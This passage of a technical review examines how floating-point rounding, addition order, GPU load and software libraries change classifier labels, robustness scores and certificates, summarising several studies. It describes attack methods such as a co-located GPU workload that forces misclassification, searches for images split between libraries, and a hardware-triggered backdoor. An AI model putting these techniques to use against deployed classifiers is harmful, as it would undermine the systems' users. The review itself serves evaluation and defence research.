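To find how close an input must be to the boundary for the order of addition to matter, they moved the points away from the boundary in steps of 10⁻¹². At least one simulated order changed the label until the distance reached 2,400 steps, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁹. In the real runs, the changes stopped at 700 steps, or 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Beyond those distances, the total is too far from zero for the rounding error to reverse its sign.

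Shanmugavelu and colleagues say that their choice of weights reduces the number of orders from 1,000 factorial to 1,000, since only the position of the large weight matters. That would be true if the 999 small products were equal, but they differ when x is random, so the true extremes may lie outside the simulated range.

The reported spread also looks too large for FP64, the number format the paper gives. Each FP64 operation has a relative error of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. For inputs with a standard deviation of 1, the absolute values of the products add up to about 0.8. A standard bound on the total error is the number of terms times the relative error times this sum, or 1,000 × 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ × 0.8, which is about 10⁻¹³. The reported spread is some 30,000 times larger and would fit FP32, or FP64 with very large inputs. The comparison between simulated and real orders still holds if both used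 the same settings, but the absolute distances are doubtful as figures for FP64.

### Searching for a bad order

If bad orders are rare, finding them by repeating the same run takes many runs. Shanmugavelu and colleagues therefore tried two ways of searching for them directly.

The first, called a learnable permutation, optimises the order of addition, much as PGD optimises the pixels. A permutation matrix P, a table of zeros and ones with a single 1 in each row and column, rearranges the products before the program adds them. Gradient methods need quantities that vary smoothly, so the search temporarily allows fractional entries in P and adjusts them to raise the loss. It then converts the result to the nearest valid permutation, runs the network with the additions in that order and checks the label.

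The result is a heuristic estimate that can err in both directions, although the paper describes it as a worst-case bound. The search may miss an order that would change the label, which makes the model look more robust than it is. It also assumes that every order is possible, so it may count a failure that no GPU would produce.

The gradient may also be a poor guide for the search. Software computes gradients as if each addition were exact, and in exact arithmetic the order has no effect. The gradient can respond to the fractional entries in P, but it carries no information about the rounding errors that the search is supposed to exploit. The final check still ensures that each misclassification is real for the order found.

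The second method uses an automated search to choose another program to run on the same GPU. The two programs compete for the processor, which shifts the order of the additions towards one that gives the wrong label. On the linear classifier, this produced the intended label at least 82.7% of the time, including at distances from the boundary where ordinary runs no longer changed the label. The method stopped working at 2,400 steps, where the simulated orders had also stopped changing the label.

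### Graph networks on CORA

Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran a realistic test on graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. They used CORA, a collection of scientific papers linked by citations, where the task is to assign each paper to a subject. The main experiment used GraphSAGE, a network in which each layer updates the numbers for a paper by combining them with those of the papers linked to it.

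Neighbours in a graph have no natural order, and PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library for graph networks, combines them with atomic additions by default. Graph networks are therefore well suited to detecting the effect of addition order, but its size in them is a poor basis for estimating its size in other networks. The forward pass of an ordinary image classifier consists mostly of convolutions and matrix multiplications, which usually add their terms in a fixed order on a given machine. Shanmugavelu and colleagues expect their results to generalise to other architectures, but they tested only graph networks and leave broader tests to future work.

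They trained 100 copies of a 10-layer GraphSAGE for 25 epochs (passes through the training data) and tested each on 500 papers. The four tests were:

- **Deterministic:** they replaced the atomic additions with an operation that has a fixed order.
- **Non-deterministic:** they ran each input 10,000 times with atomic additions and counted it as wrong if any run gave the wrong label.
- **Learned worst order:** they searched for a bad order separately for each input, using 1,000 optimisation steps.
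- **Background workload:** they counted an input as wrong if the second program caused a misclassification in at least 75% of 1,000 runs.

The inputs were unaltered, randomly perturbed or attacked. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and what the paper calls a targeted attack, which shrinks the gap between the two most likely classes. The scale factor ε sets the size of the change and is not comparable with a pixel budget such as 8/255. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of 500, and the standard deviation across the 100 trained models, for eight of the 21 rows.

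| Attack | ε | Deterministic | Non-deterministic | Learned worst order | Background workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 405 ± 9 | 405 ± 11 | 402 ± 8 | 403 ± 8 |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 369 ± 9 | 369 ± 9 | 369 ± 9 | 369 ± 9 |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 340 ± 9 | 340 ± 10 | 321 ± 16 | 328 ± 9 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 326 ± 9 | 326 ± 9 | 309 ± 8 | 313 ± 7 |
| Random | 0.01 | 405 ± 9 | 405 ± 9 | 405 ± 9 | 405 ± 9 |
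| Random | 0.1 | 402 ± 9 | 402 ± 9 | 383 ± 18 | 389 ± 20 |
| Targeted | 0.01 | 316 ± 9 | 316 ± 10 | 298 ± 21 | 303 ± 21 |
| Targeted | 0.1 | 293 ± 9 | 293 ± 9 | 284 ± 15 | 288 ± 17 |

The first two columns of results have the same average in every row, including the 13 not shown here. The paper rounds these averages to whole numbers, so atomic additions changed them by less than one input in 500, or 0.2 percentage points. This is a strong result because one wrong label in 10,000 runs was enough to count an input as wrong.

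The larger drops appear only when something makes the order of addition worse. The background workload lowered the average by up to 13 papers, and the learned worst order lowered it by up to 19. Neither had any effect in eight of the 21 rows.

### Average over runs and worst case over orders

When a model's outputs vary between runs, its score can be defined in several ways. Suppose an input gets the wrong label with probability p on each run. In a score averaged over runs, it counts as p of an error. Under an "any failure in N runs" rule, it counts as wrong with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Under a worst-case rule, it counts as wrong if some possible order of addition gives it the wrong label, however unlikely that order is.

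Shanmugavelu and colleagues note that a misclassification may occur as rarely as once in a thousand identical runs. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 0.1% in a single run, 63% in 1,000 runs and 99.995% in 10,000. If 10 of 500 inputs failed at this rate and the others never failed, the average score would fall by 0.002 percentage points, while a score that counts only inputs that never fail in 10,000 runs would fall by 2 points. Such a score can only stay the same or fall as the number of runs grows, so it means little unless the evaluators also publish that number.

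An input that never fails in 10,000 independent runs probably has a failure probability p below 0.0003, since a larger value would have produced a failure at least 95% of the time. This bound applies only to the conditions of those runs. A different load on the GPU can make a rare order of addition common, which is how the background workload has its effect.

A user who wants to know how often the model will be right needs the average, while someone worried about an attacker who shares the GPU needs something closer to the worst case. The background-workload column probably overstates what a single workload could do, however. The most effective workload varied erratically from input to input, so one workload would be unlikely to cause all 13 errors at once.

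The attack's success also depends on the 75% requirement, which Shanmugavelu and colleagues call arbitrary. They found that the attack became ineffective when they required 85%. When they required 20% or less, it always worked and brought the accuracy closer to that under the learned worst order.

### The spread across trained models

The standard deviation in the deterministic column is about 9 papers, or 1.8 percentage points. Most of the drops caused by a bad order are no larger than that, and the largest are about twice that size. Someone who trained the network once and compared its score with that of somebody else's copy could not tell whether a difference came from a bad order or a slightly different model.

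The 100 models started from identical weights with fixed random seeds. Shanmugavelu and colleagues had earlier found that atomic additions during training produce different weights, and they wanted to include this effect. If the fixed seeds removed all other randomness, the order of addition during training accounts for the whole spread of 9 papers. Its effect during inference averaged less than one paper, so controlling it would matter far more during training.

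Most of the spread for unaltered inputs must come from differences between the models. In that row, the deviation is 11 in the non-deterministic column and still 9 in the deterministic one, where the order of addition is fixed at inference. The paper instead takes the large deviations as a sign that unaltered inputs are vulnerable to changes in the order of addition.

However, chance does not explain the larger drops. For the targeted attack at ε = 0.01, the average falls by 13 papers, while the standard errors of the two averages, each taken over 100 models, are 0.9 and 2.1 papers. The standard deviation also rises from 9 to 21 under the background workload, which suggests that a few models lost many correct answers and others lost almost none.

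The size of the drops is harder to explain. If the margins of the 500 papers were spread evenly between −1 and 1, they would have to shift by about 0.05 to make 13 correct labels wrong. Logits would have to change by at least 0.026 each, about 200,000 times the spacing of FP32 numbers just above 1. Papers in CORA have only about four neighbours on average, so each sum is short, and reordering it can change the result by only a few units in the last place.

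Ten layers could amplify such a change, and the targeted attack pushes inputs towards the decision boundary, where margins are small. Random noise isn't directed at the boundary, yet at ε = 0.1 the background workload also reduced the number of correctly classified papers by 13. Shanmugavelu and colleagues nevertheless describe random attacks as minimally affected. The workload reduced the number by two at ε = 0 and at ε = 0.00001, but not at the next three noise levels. The text reports neither the margins nor the logit deviations for these networks, so the cause remains unclear.

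### Where the 4.6% comes from

Shanmugavelu and colleagues put the possible overestimate at "up to 4.6%" in their March 2025 abstract. Their revised abstract of August 2025 has "up to 4.6", with no unit, and omits the remark that the effect is particularly significant for inputs close to the decision boundary.

The body of the March version attributes the number to the targeted attack at ε = 0.01 under the background workload. In that row, the average falls from 316 correct answers (63.2%) to 303 (60.6%), a drop of 2.6 percentage points, or 4.1% of the starting figure.

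Neither number is 4.6. A drop of 4.6 percentage points would be 23 papers, and the largest drop in the table is 19. Rounding the averages to whole numbers does not explain the relative figure either, because the largest drop consistent with the printed values, from 316.5 to 302.5, is 4.4% of the starting score. Dividing by the lower score instead, as the word "overestimated" might suggest, gives 4.3%, which could reach 4.6% only if both averages had been rounded by nearly the maximum amount. The closest match elsewhere is the fall from 301 to 287 for PGD at ε = 0.1, which is 4.65%, but that result is for a different attack and uses the learned worst order.

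There is therefore no straightforward way to get the 4.6% from the printed averages. The figure to quote for that row is 2.6 percentage points, with the caveat that a background program had been selected to cause the errors. For ordinary repeated runs, the figure is less than 0.2 points.

### What changes the order

In a separate experiment, Shanmugavelu and colleagues recorded the order of the additions directly. They used atomic additions to sum 20 lists of a million FP64 numbers and noted when each group of threads added its result. They repeated each test ten times, with and without another workload on the GPU.

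Kendall's τ measures how similar two orders of addition are. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. The share of pairs of terms that two runs put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. On NVIDIA's GH200 processor with no other workload running, τ between runs ranged from 0.31 to 0.70 and was most often about 0.66, so two runs typically agreed on the order of about 83% of pairs. The real orders are therefore far from random, which supports the explanation for the narrow spread of the 1,000 real dot products.

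When they compared runs with and without the other workload, τ ranged from 0.32 to 0.73, with a mean of 0.67. They conclude that other workloads significantly influence the order and widen the range of possible orders. The clearest evidence is that the distribution had one peak without the workload and two with it. The range of τ was almost the same for pairs of unloaded runs, so a loaded run resembled an unloaded run about as closely as two unloaded runs resembled each other. On the older V100, the values varied less, but the distribution under load again had several peaks.

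Partitioning the processor also affected how much the order of addition varied. A GH200 can be split into as many as seven parts for different users, and Shanmugavelu and colleagues tested six configurations. The order varied more in large partitions, which have more compute units working at once, than in small ones. A cloud customer may not know the size of the partition or what else is running on the processor, so repeated tests on one rented machine may cover only some of the orders that will occur once the model is deployed.

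Limiting the processor's power, which lowers its clock speed, had no noticeable effect on the order of addition. None of these tests measured labels, so they don't show how many predictions a different order would change.

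## The same image classifier on different processors and software libraries

Moving a trained image classifier to another processor or software library changes the last digits of its logits, much as changing the order of atomic additions does on a single GPU. This seldom changes the predicted label. Saved adversarial images are more likely to change label than ordinary photographs, because some attacks leave them so close to the decision boundary that a tiny change in the logits can move them across it.

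### One network on 75 platforms

*Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) compares the outputs of the same trained networks on 75 platforms, 64 with CPUs and 11 with GPUs. All platforms used the same version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework. For a single network and input, they returned up to 26 different lists of class probabilities.

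The CPUs produced between 3 and 16 different outputs, depending on the network, but each CPU platform gave the same output on every run. The GPUs produced 8 to 10 different outputs, and no two GPUs gave the same one. In 39 of 99 GPU tests, the output also varied between runs on the same machine.

On CPUs, the main cause was vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. A 256-bit instruction handles eight FP32 numbers and a 512-bit instruction handles sixteen, so a long sum can split into eight partial sums on one chip and sixteen on another. Schlögl and colleagues grouped the processors by the vector instructions they support, and the groups matched the different outputs. Nine types of Intel and AMD processor gave five different outputs with two cores each but only three with 16 or more, because each core's share of the work became too small for the widest instructions.

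On GPUs, outputs varied mainly because of the choice of convolution algorithm. A convolution slides a small filter across the image and adds up products at every position. Some algorithms turn this into a matrix multiplication. Others, such as Winograd's, first transform the image and the filter to save multiplications, which adds further rounding errors. TensorFlow timed every candidate once on random data, just before the first inference, and used the fastest for each layer. On two of the GPUs, it selected equivalent algorithms for the first 16 convolutions of a network and different ones for the last three, where the outputs began to differ. On a third GPU, 33 repetitions of the same inference produced six sequences of algorithms and four different outputs, because other activity on the machine can change which candidate is fastest. Atomic additions did not contribute to the variation,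 which disappeared once Schlögl and colleagues controlled for the algorithm.

TensorFlow has a deterministic setting that uses the first available algorithm instead of the fastest, but another GPU may support different algorithms. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that recomputed training steps matched exactly on the same hardware when automatic algorithm selection was off. On a different GPU, the error was larger than with automatic selection on.

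Schlögl and colleagues also converted a network to other number formats and ran it on 14 CPU configurations. The network produced nine different outputs in FP32, four in FP64 and three in FP16. The differences between outputs can still be larger in FP16 than in FP32, because any deviation that remains after rounding is at least one FP16 step, which is 8,192 times larger than an FP32 step.

One of their figures exaggerates the size of the deviations. They count the leading significand bits on which two outputs agree. In large single convolutions this count fell to zero for at least one value, and they conclude that the value differed by a factor of two or more. But the count can also be zero for neighbouring numbers, such as 1.5 and the FP32 number just below it, which differ in the first bit after the leading 1.

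### How often ordinary images change label

Schlögl and colleagues report that the deviations rarely changed the label of a natural image, so test accuracy does not reveal them. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four ImageNet classifiers for several software libraries and compared their labels for 7,854 photographs with those of the original networks, which ran in PyTorch on a CPU. In strict FP32, no library changed any labels, although logits differed by up to 0.0045. TF32 changed between 1 and 9 labels per network, and FP16 between 10 and 26. NVIDIA's TensorRT library allows TF32 by default, so someone who converts a network "in FP32" may get the TF32 result.

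The number format probably matters more than the GPU model. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) tested small networks for tabular data on three NVIDIA GPUs. On two datasets, the TF32 number format changed the decisions for the same records on all three GPUs. On another dataset, it changed the decision for one record on one GPU and for a different record on the other two.

Conversion to 8-bit integers had a much larger effect. One library's 8-bit version of ResNet-50 changed the label of 4.07% of Rane's photographs, or about 320, yet accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points. The conversion corrected 102 errors and introduced 114, and the other changes were from one wrong label to another. The result also depended on the calibration images, a small sample that the converter uses to choose its rounding scales. Two 8-bit versions made with different samples disagreed on 3.44% of the photographs.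 A robustness score measured on one 8-bit version may therefore not apply to another conversion of the same network.

### Images built to split two libraries

Natural images rarely lie in the narrow gap between two platforms' decision boundaries, but an attacker can search for images that do. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) searched for valid 8-bit images that the same network labels differently under two linear algebra libraries. They call these images Chimera examples. They tested six libraries, which supply the matrix multiplications behind frameworks such as PyTorch. Five run on CPUs (OpenBLAS, BLIS, Eigen, Intel MKL and Apple Accelerate) and one runs on NVIDIA GPUs (cuBLAS).

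The differences between libraries have no useful gradient, so the search uses gradients only to stay near the decision boundary:

1. Attack the image on one library for 2,000 rounds to bring it close to the boundary.
2. Round it to whole pixel levels and classify it with both libraries. Stop if the labels differ.
3. Compute a gradient on each library at the rounded image. One gradient leads towards the true class and the other towards a randomly chosen wrong class.
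4. Average the two gradients, use the result to move the unrounded image and return to step 2, for up to 3,000 rounds.

The two gradients largely oppose each other, so the image stays near the boundary while the search tests one valid image after another. In comparisons between CPU libraries on CIFAR-10, the search found about 2.2 times as many Chimera examples when it took the gradients at the rounded image instead of the unrounded one.

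For each pair of libraries, Möller and colleagues ran the search from 1,024 images on CIFAR-10 and FMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), and from 128 on ImageNet. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the pairs.

| Dataset | Two CPU libraries | CPU library and GPU library |
|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | 16–22% | 17–24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9–18% | 95–96% |
| ImageNet | 27–44% | 100% |

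These rates do not measure the share of saved adversarial images that would change label on another machine. The search can test thousands of candidates for each starting image, and Möller and colleagues set no perturbation budget.

They attribute the jump in the last column to convolution. In PyTorch, the five CPU libraries appear to share one convolution routine, so their results differ only in the fully connected layers. The GPU has its own routine, and a convolution involves so many additions that the deviations grow. The FMNIST results fit this explanation. That network has no convolutions, and the GPU library was about as hard to distinguish from a CPU library as the CPU libraries were from each other.

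The number format may have contributed too. The GPU was an RTX 3090, and on GPUs of that generation, PyTorch by default allows TF32 in convolutions but not in ordinary matrix multiplications. Möller and colleagues say they used 32-bit floats with a 23-bit significand throughout, but don't mention this setting. If they left it on, part of the gap between CPU and GPU comes from TF32 rather than from the order of addition.

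### The size of the gap, and two defences

Möller and colleagues measured the regions of disagreement by randomly changing the Chimera examples, this time without rounding to pixel levels, and checking whether the libraries still disagreed. Between CPU libraries, the regions rarely extended beyond 100 units in the last place of the pixel values. Between CPU and GPU on CIFAR-10, they extended up to about 100,000 units. For a pixel value between 0.5 and 1, these distances are 0.0015 and 1.5 levels on the 8-bit scale.

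The regions where CPU libraries disagree are therefore much narrower than one pixel level. A search restricted to whole levels can still find them because it can change thousands of pixel values by one level each, and the enormous number of possible combinations have slightly different margins.

Random changes also make the regions look wider than they are for an attack, because their effects on the margin partly cancel, while the effects of changes that follow the gradient add up. If every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image had the same influence and moved by the same amount, the region would be about 55 (√3,072) times thinner in the gradient's direction than in a random direction.

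Adversarial training did not remove these regions. When Möller and colleagues trained the FMNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on PGD images, the success rate of their search fell by 30–40%, but more rounds in the first stage raised it again. Adversarial training moves the decision boundary further from the training images, but each library still computes a slightly different boundary. The gap between these boundaries remains, and the search has to go further to reach it.

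Their own defence adds a little noise to each image before the network classifies it. A secret key and the image together determine the noise, so the same image always gets the same label, but an attacker without the key cannot predict exactly what the noisy image will be. The noise was as large as the regions of disagreement and did not lower test accuracy. It reduced the attack's success rate from 19.20% to zero on FMNIST and from 95.26% to zero between CPU and GPU on CIFAR-10. Between CPU libraries on CIFAR-10, the rate fell from 18.04% to 0.69%.

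The noise only hides the gap from an attacker, since the two libraries still compute different logits for the noisy image. If both machines used the same key, the noise could make replays of boundary images more consistent, because it would push most of those images out of the gap. It would also push some of them back to the correct label.

### Replaying ordinary adversarial images

In the same study, Möller and colleagues tested whether simpler ways of reaching the decision boundary also produce images that two libraries classify differently. These comparison methods are more informative about robustness scores than the main attack. The table gives average success rates, in per cent.

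| Method | FMNIST | CIFAR-10, two CPU libraries | CIFAR-10, CPU and GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimera search | 19.19 | 13.61 | 95.26 |
| Iterated FGSM that approaches the boundary | 0 | 1.41 | 67.38 |
| Binary search between two images | below 0.1 | below 0.1 | 18.14 |
| Carlini and Wagner's minimum-distance attack | 0 | 0 | 1.76 |

The last row matters most for scores because it covers an attack that evaluators actually use. Only 1.76% of its images, or about 18 in 1,024, got different labels on CPU and GPU, and none got different labels across CPU libraries. If an evaluator saved these images on one processor and replayed them on the other, robust accuracy would change by at most 1.76 percentage points.

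The rate comes from one small, undefended network and could be higher or lower for other models. Rounding may also have reduced it, because a Chimera example has to be a valid 8-bit image and rounding moves an image off the boundary. Adversarial inputs saved as raw FP32 arrays could lie closer to the boundary and cause disagreements more often. The absence of disagreements between CPU libraries in 1,024 images is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

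An attack's stopping rule largely determines how reliably its images still fool the classifier on another machine. For example, a minimum-distance attack might end with a binary search between the original image, with a margin of 1, and an adversarial one, with a margin of −1. If the margin changes evenly between them, ten halvings leave the adversarial image with a margin between 0 and −0.002. If the logits differ by at most 0.00001 between the two machines, only margins within 0.00002 of zero can change sign. About 1% of the adversarial images fall in that range after ten halvings, and all of them do after 20.

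Now suppose PGD stops at the first wrong label and each step lowers the margin by 0.5. The final margin is then between 0 and −0.5, and only 0.004% of the images fall within the earlier range. The share is even smaller if PGD continues to raise the loss after the label has changed. Shanmugavelu and colleagues found on a single GPU that the order of addition stops mattering once an input is far enough from the boundary.

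Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) show in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* that an image near the decision boundary can get a different label when only the GPU changes. They altered a network's weights so that the boundary passed next to a chosen image. With a vision transformer, this step alone gave the image different labels on two NVIDIA GPUs in 56% of attempts. The underlying numerical differences are tiny. For a sum whose exact value is 1, an A100 returned a result one unit in the last place below 1, and an H100 returned one 16 units below.

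For AutoAttack, the fragile images are mainly those that only FAB breaks. On the Wang and Zhang model, targeted Auto-PGD missed about 400 images that the other attacks broke. Even if FAB was responsible for all of them and 1.76% failed on another processor, the replayed score would rise by only about 0.07 points, or seven images. On most models the rise would be close to zero.

### An illustration for a 10,000-image benchmark

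As in the earlier calculation for rounded outputs, assume that the final margins of 1,000 of the 10,000 saved images are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. These margins are for illustration and were not measured. If no logit differs by more than d in a replay, the 2d bound then implies that at most 4,000 × d images can change between right and wrong.

For FP32, a small deviation might be 0.00001, about ten units in the last place for a logit near 10. Rane measured a large one, 0.0045. The measurements for coarser formats come from other kinds of network. *AllotNet* (2026), a small model of choices in humanitarian aid, gave bit-exact results in FP32 on a GPU but deviated by up to 0.0485 in TF32. *GPU-Accelerated Optimization of Transformer-Based Neural Networks for Real-Time Inference* (2026) reports maximum FP16 errors of 0.041 and 0.059 for two language models. So 0.05 is a reasonable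 guess for both TF32 and FP16, though image classifiers may differ.

| Arithmetic | Assumed d | Images that could change | Largest change in score | Expected changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, small deviation | 0.00001 | 0.04 | 0.0004 points | 0.002 |
| FP32, large deviation | 0.0045 | 18 | 0.18 points | 0.9 |
| TF32 or FP16 | 0.05 | 200 | 2 points | 10 |

The last column accounts for most logits deviating much less than the worst one. If the deviations follow a bell curve and d is the largest of several million, the margin typically changes by about a fifth of d, and the expected number of changed labels is 1,000 times that change. These estimates are of the same order as Rane's counts on ordinary photographs, which were zero in FP32, at most 9 in TF32 and at most 26 in FP16.

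Changes in opposite directions partly cancel. Ten changed labels would typically move the score by about √10, or three images, which is 0.03 points.

The assumption of evenly spread margins fails for attacks that stop at the boundary. Suppose such an attack left 1,000 successful images with margins between −0.01 and 0. With d at 0.05, roughly a third of them would return to the correct label, and the replayed score would rise by more than three points. In FP32 with the small deviation, the expected number of images returning to the correct label would be less than one.

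The bound can also be used to check published examples. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) attributes a change in the order of two logits, 2.31 and 2.29, to a deviation of 0.0002. The logits differ by 0.02, so at least one has to move by 0.01 or more for their order to change. In the example, the second logit actually rises by 0.0203. The paper's trials in FP16 and bfloat16 produced no changed predictions.

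### Reruns of leaderboard scores

No one seems to have published a rerun of AutoAttack, or of a RobustBench entry, in which only the GPU, the batch size or the TF32 setting changed. The closest evidence is the four-seed test by Croce and colleagues, which found a spread of at most 0.018 points. Every run used a single V100 GPU, so the test does not show the effect of changing hardware. The V100 also predates TF32, so someone who repeats the evaluation on a newer GPU with PyTorch's default settings may unknowingly run the convolutions in TF32, changing both the processor and the number format.

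Other repeated attacks are similarly stable. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) reports four runs of a learned attack on each of four CIFAR-10 defences. On each defence, the highest and lowest robust accuracy differed by at most 0.02 percentage points, or two images in 10,000. If changing the GPU in FP32 disturbs the search no more than rerunning the attack does, the total should change just as little. That is a reasonable expectation for models whose gradients guide the attack properly, but no one has confirmed it.

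Batch size can change a score for reasons largely unrelated to the order of addition. In *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, larger batches weakened the attack only when it averaged the loss over the batch. If two evaluations with different batch sizes disagree by more than a few images, the attack code's handling of the loss is a more likely cause than rounding.

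### Different implementations of the same attack

Rewriting an attack for another software library can change the result far more than running the same code on another processor. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six public libraries and the attacks' original authors. Each implementation was limited to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

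AttackBench scores an attack by its optimality, which compares the changes it needs with the smallest changes that any of the tested attacks found. Plotting robust accuracy against the perturbation budget gives a falling curve, and the area A under it is the average change that the attack needs per image. The score is

ξ = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*),

where ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images, A* is the area for the best result on each image, and ε₀ is the budget at which the best results leave no image correct. An attack that always matches the best result scores 100%.

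For Auto-PGD on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm, the original code scored 97.5% and the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) scored 77.5%. Under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the changes to all pixel values, the scores were 90.9% and about 26%. Cinà and colleagues found that ART starts the attack from five random points by default, while the original uses one. The extra starts use up the 2,000 passes that AttackBench allows before the attack can try smaller perturbation budgets. Part of the gap therefore comes from this limit, and ART's version might do better without it.

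These percentages measure optimality, not robust accuracy, but an example shows how they could affect it. The example assumes that the network classifies every unaltered image correctly, that ε₀ is 40 pixel levels and that the best attacks need an average change of 10 levels. An optimality of 97.5% then corresponds to an average change of 10.75 levels, and 77.5% to 16.75 levels, which is 56% more. If the weaker code needed a 56% larger change for every image, an evaluation at 8 levels would miss every image that the better code breaks with a change between about 5.1 and 8 levels, and would count those images as robust.

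On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD scored 36.2% under the Euclidean norm and 39.1% under the ℓ∞ norm, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original used the cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used the difference-of-logits-ratio loss. They do not report a test that changes only the loss, and the two versions performed about equally well on CIFAR-10, so the loss may not explain the whole gap.

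On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested, the choice of loss changed robust accuracy by about 3 percentage points, with Auto-PGD using cross-entropy giving a higher figure than the targeted attack. That is about 300 images in 10,000, or 30 times the ten changed labels in the illustration for TF32 or FP16. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) recommends auditing an attack's code before using it, because details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss can greatly change how robust a model appears.

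## Robustness certificates and the arithmetic of the deployed network

A certificate is a claimed proof that no perturbation within the allowed budget changes the model's label for an input. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier (a program that searches for such proofs) issues a certificate. If the certificates are valid, this share is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. But most of these proofs assume the network computes with real numbers. The deployed network rounds after nearly every operation, so it can misclassify an input that a mathematically correct proof covers.

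### Two routes to a certificate

The first route bounds the network's outputs over the whole region of allowed inputs. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. If one value lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, their difference lies between 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The verifier computes these limits layer by layer until it reaches the margin. If the lower limit of the margin is positive, no allowed input changes the label. The limits are often too wide because the method treats values that depend on the same pixels as if they varied independently.

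A verifier is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies everything that is true. CROWN, which uses linear bounds instead of plain intervals, is fast but incomplete. MIPVerify is designed to be complete, and searches for the lowest margin in the region by solving a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables record which neurons are switched on.

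The second route, randomised smoothing, turns a given network into a new classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Suppose the network gives this label with probability at least p, and p is above ½. Cohen and co-authors proved in 2019 that no change with a Euclidean size below

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

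can then alter the smoothed label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so σ = 0.5 gives a certified radius of 0.64. The proof relies on overlap: a noisy copy of one image could almost as easily have come from a slightly different image, so the answers for one image carry information about its neighbours.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so evaluators estimate it. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) follows the usual practice of drawing 100,000 noisy copies of the input and using a lower confidence limit for p that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. Even if all the copies get the same label, this limit is 0.99993, so the largest certifiable radius is 3.81σ.

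### Counterexamples on verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether MIPVerify's certificates hold for networks as PyTorch runs them. They trained small convolutional networks to resist PGD. MIPVerify certified 94.63% of MNIST images at a budget of 0.1 and 44.73% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. From the certified images, they took 32 per dataset and treated each one as follows:

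1. Darken the image until MIPVerify can only just certify it.
2. Use MIPVerify to find an allowed input whose margin is almost the lowest in the region.
3. Make random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of that input, and keep those that lower the margin in PyTorch.

They repeated the search for five ways of computing a convolution and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases. The table gives the number of successful searches out of 32.

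| Convolution in PyTorch | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

Winograd's algorithm has the largest rounding errors of the five and accounts for 32 of the 82 counterexamples. In 18 cases, PyTorch already misclassified the input from step 2, so the random search was unnecessary.

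Each counterexample belongs to a darkened image that Jia and Rinard had prepared to lie at the edge of what MIPVerify certifies. None invalidates the certificate of an original test image, so the 26% success rate is not an error rate for certified robust accuracy.

Incomplete verifiers have some protection against such errors because their bounds are loose. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. To make it issue a false certificate, Jia and Rinard had to build a network in which the winning class led by only 10⁻⁷.

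### Inputs inside certified radii

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, left the test images unaltered and searched for adversarial inputs just inside the certified radius. They began with linear classifiers, which assign a class by the sign of w·x + b. The distance from x to the decision boundary has an exact formula,

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

so in real arithmetic no adversarial input can lie closer than R. A computer rounds R, however, and if it rounds up, an adversarial input can fit into the gap.

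Computing the size of the perturbation also involves rounding, so attacks were judged by two tests. The weak test accepts a violation if the computed size is no larger than the computed radius. The strong test uses a guaranteed upper bound on the size, so rounding in that calculation cannot produce a false success. On classifiers with random weights, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time under the weak test and 5% under the strong one. A rate of 50% would be expected if the computer rounded the radius up half the time.

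For linear classifiers trained on pairs of MNIST digits, the attack's highest success rates were 23.24% under the weak test and 0.16% under the strong one. Under the strong test, the attack had no successes on 34 of the 45 digit pairs.

The violations were tiny. For one image, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the adversarial change had a computed size of 333.6087764918924. Certified robust accuracy normally counts the images certified at one fixed budget, so a radius error this small affects the count only if an image's true radius matches the budget to about twelve decimal places.

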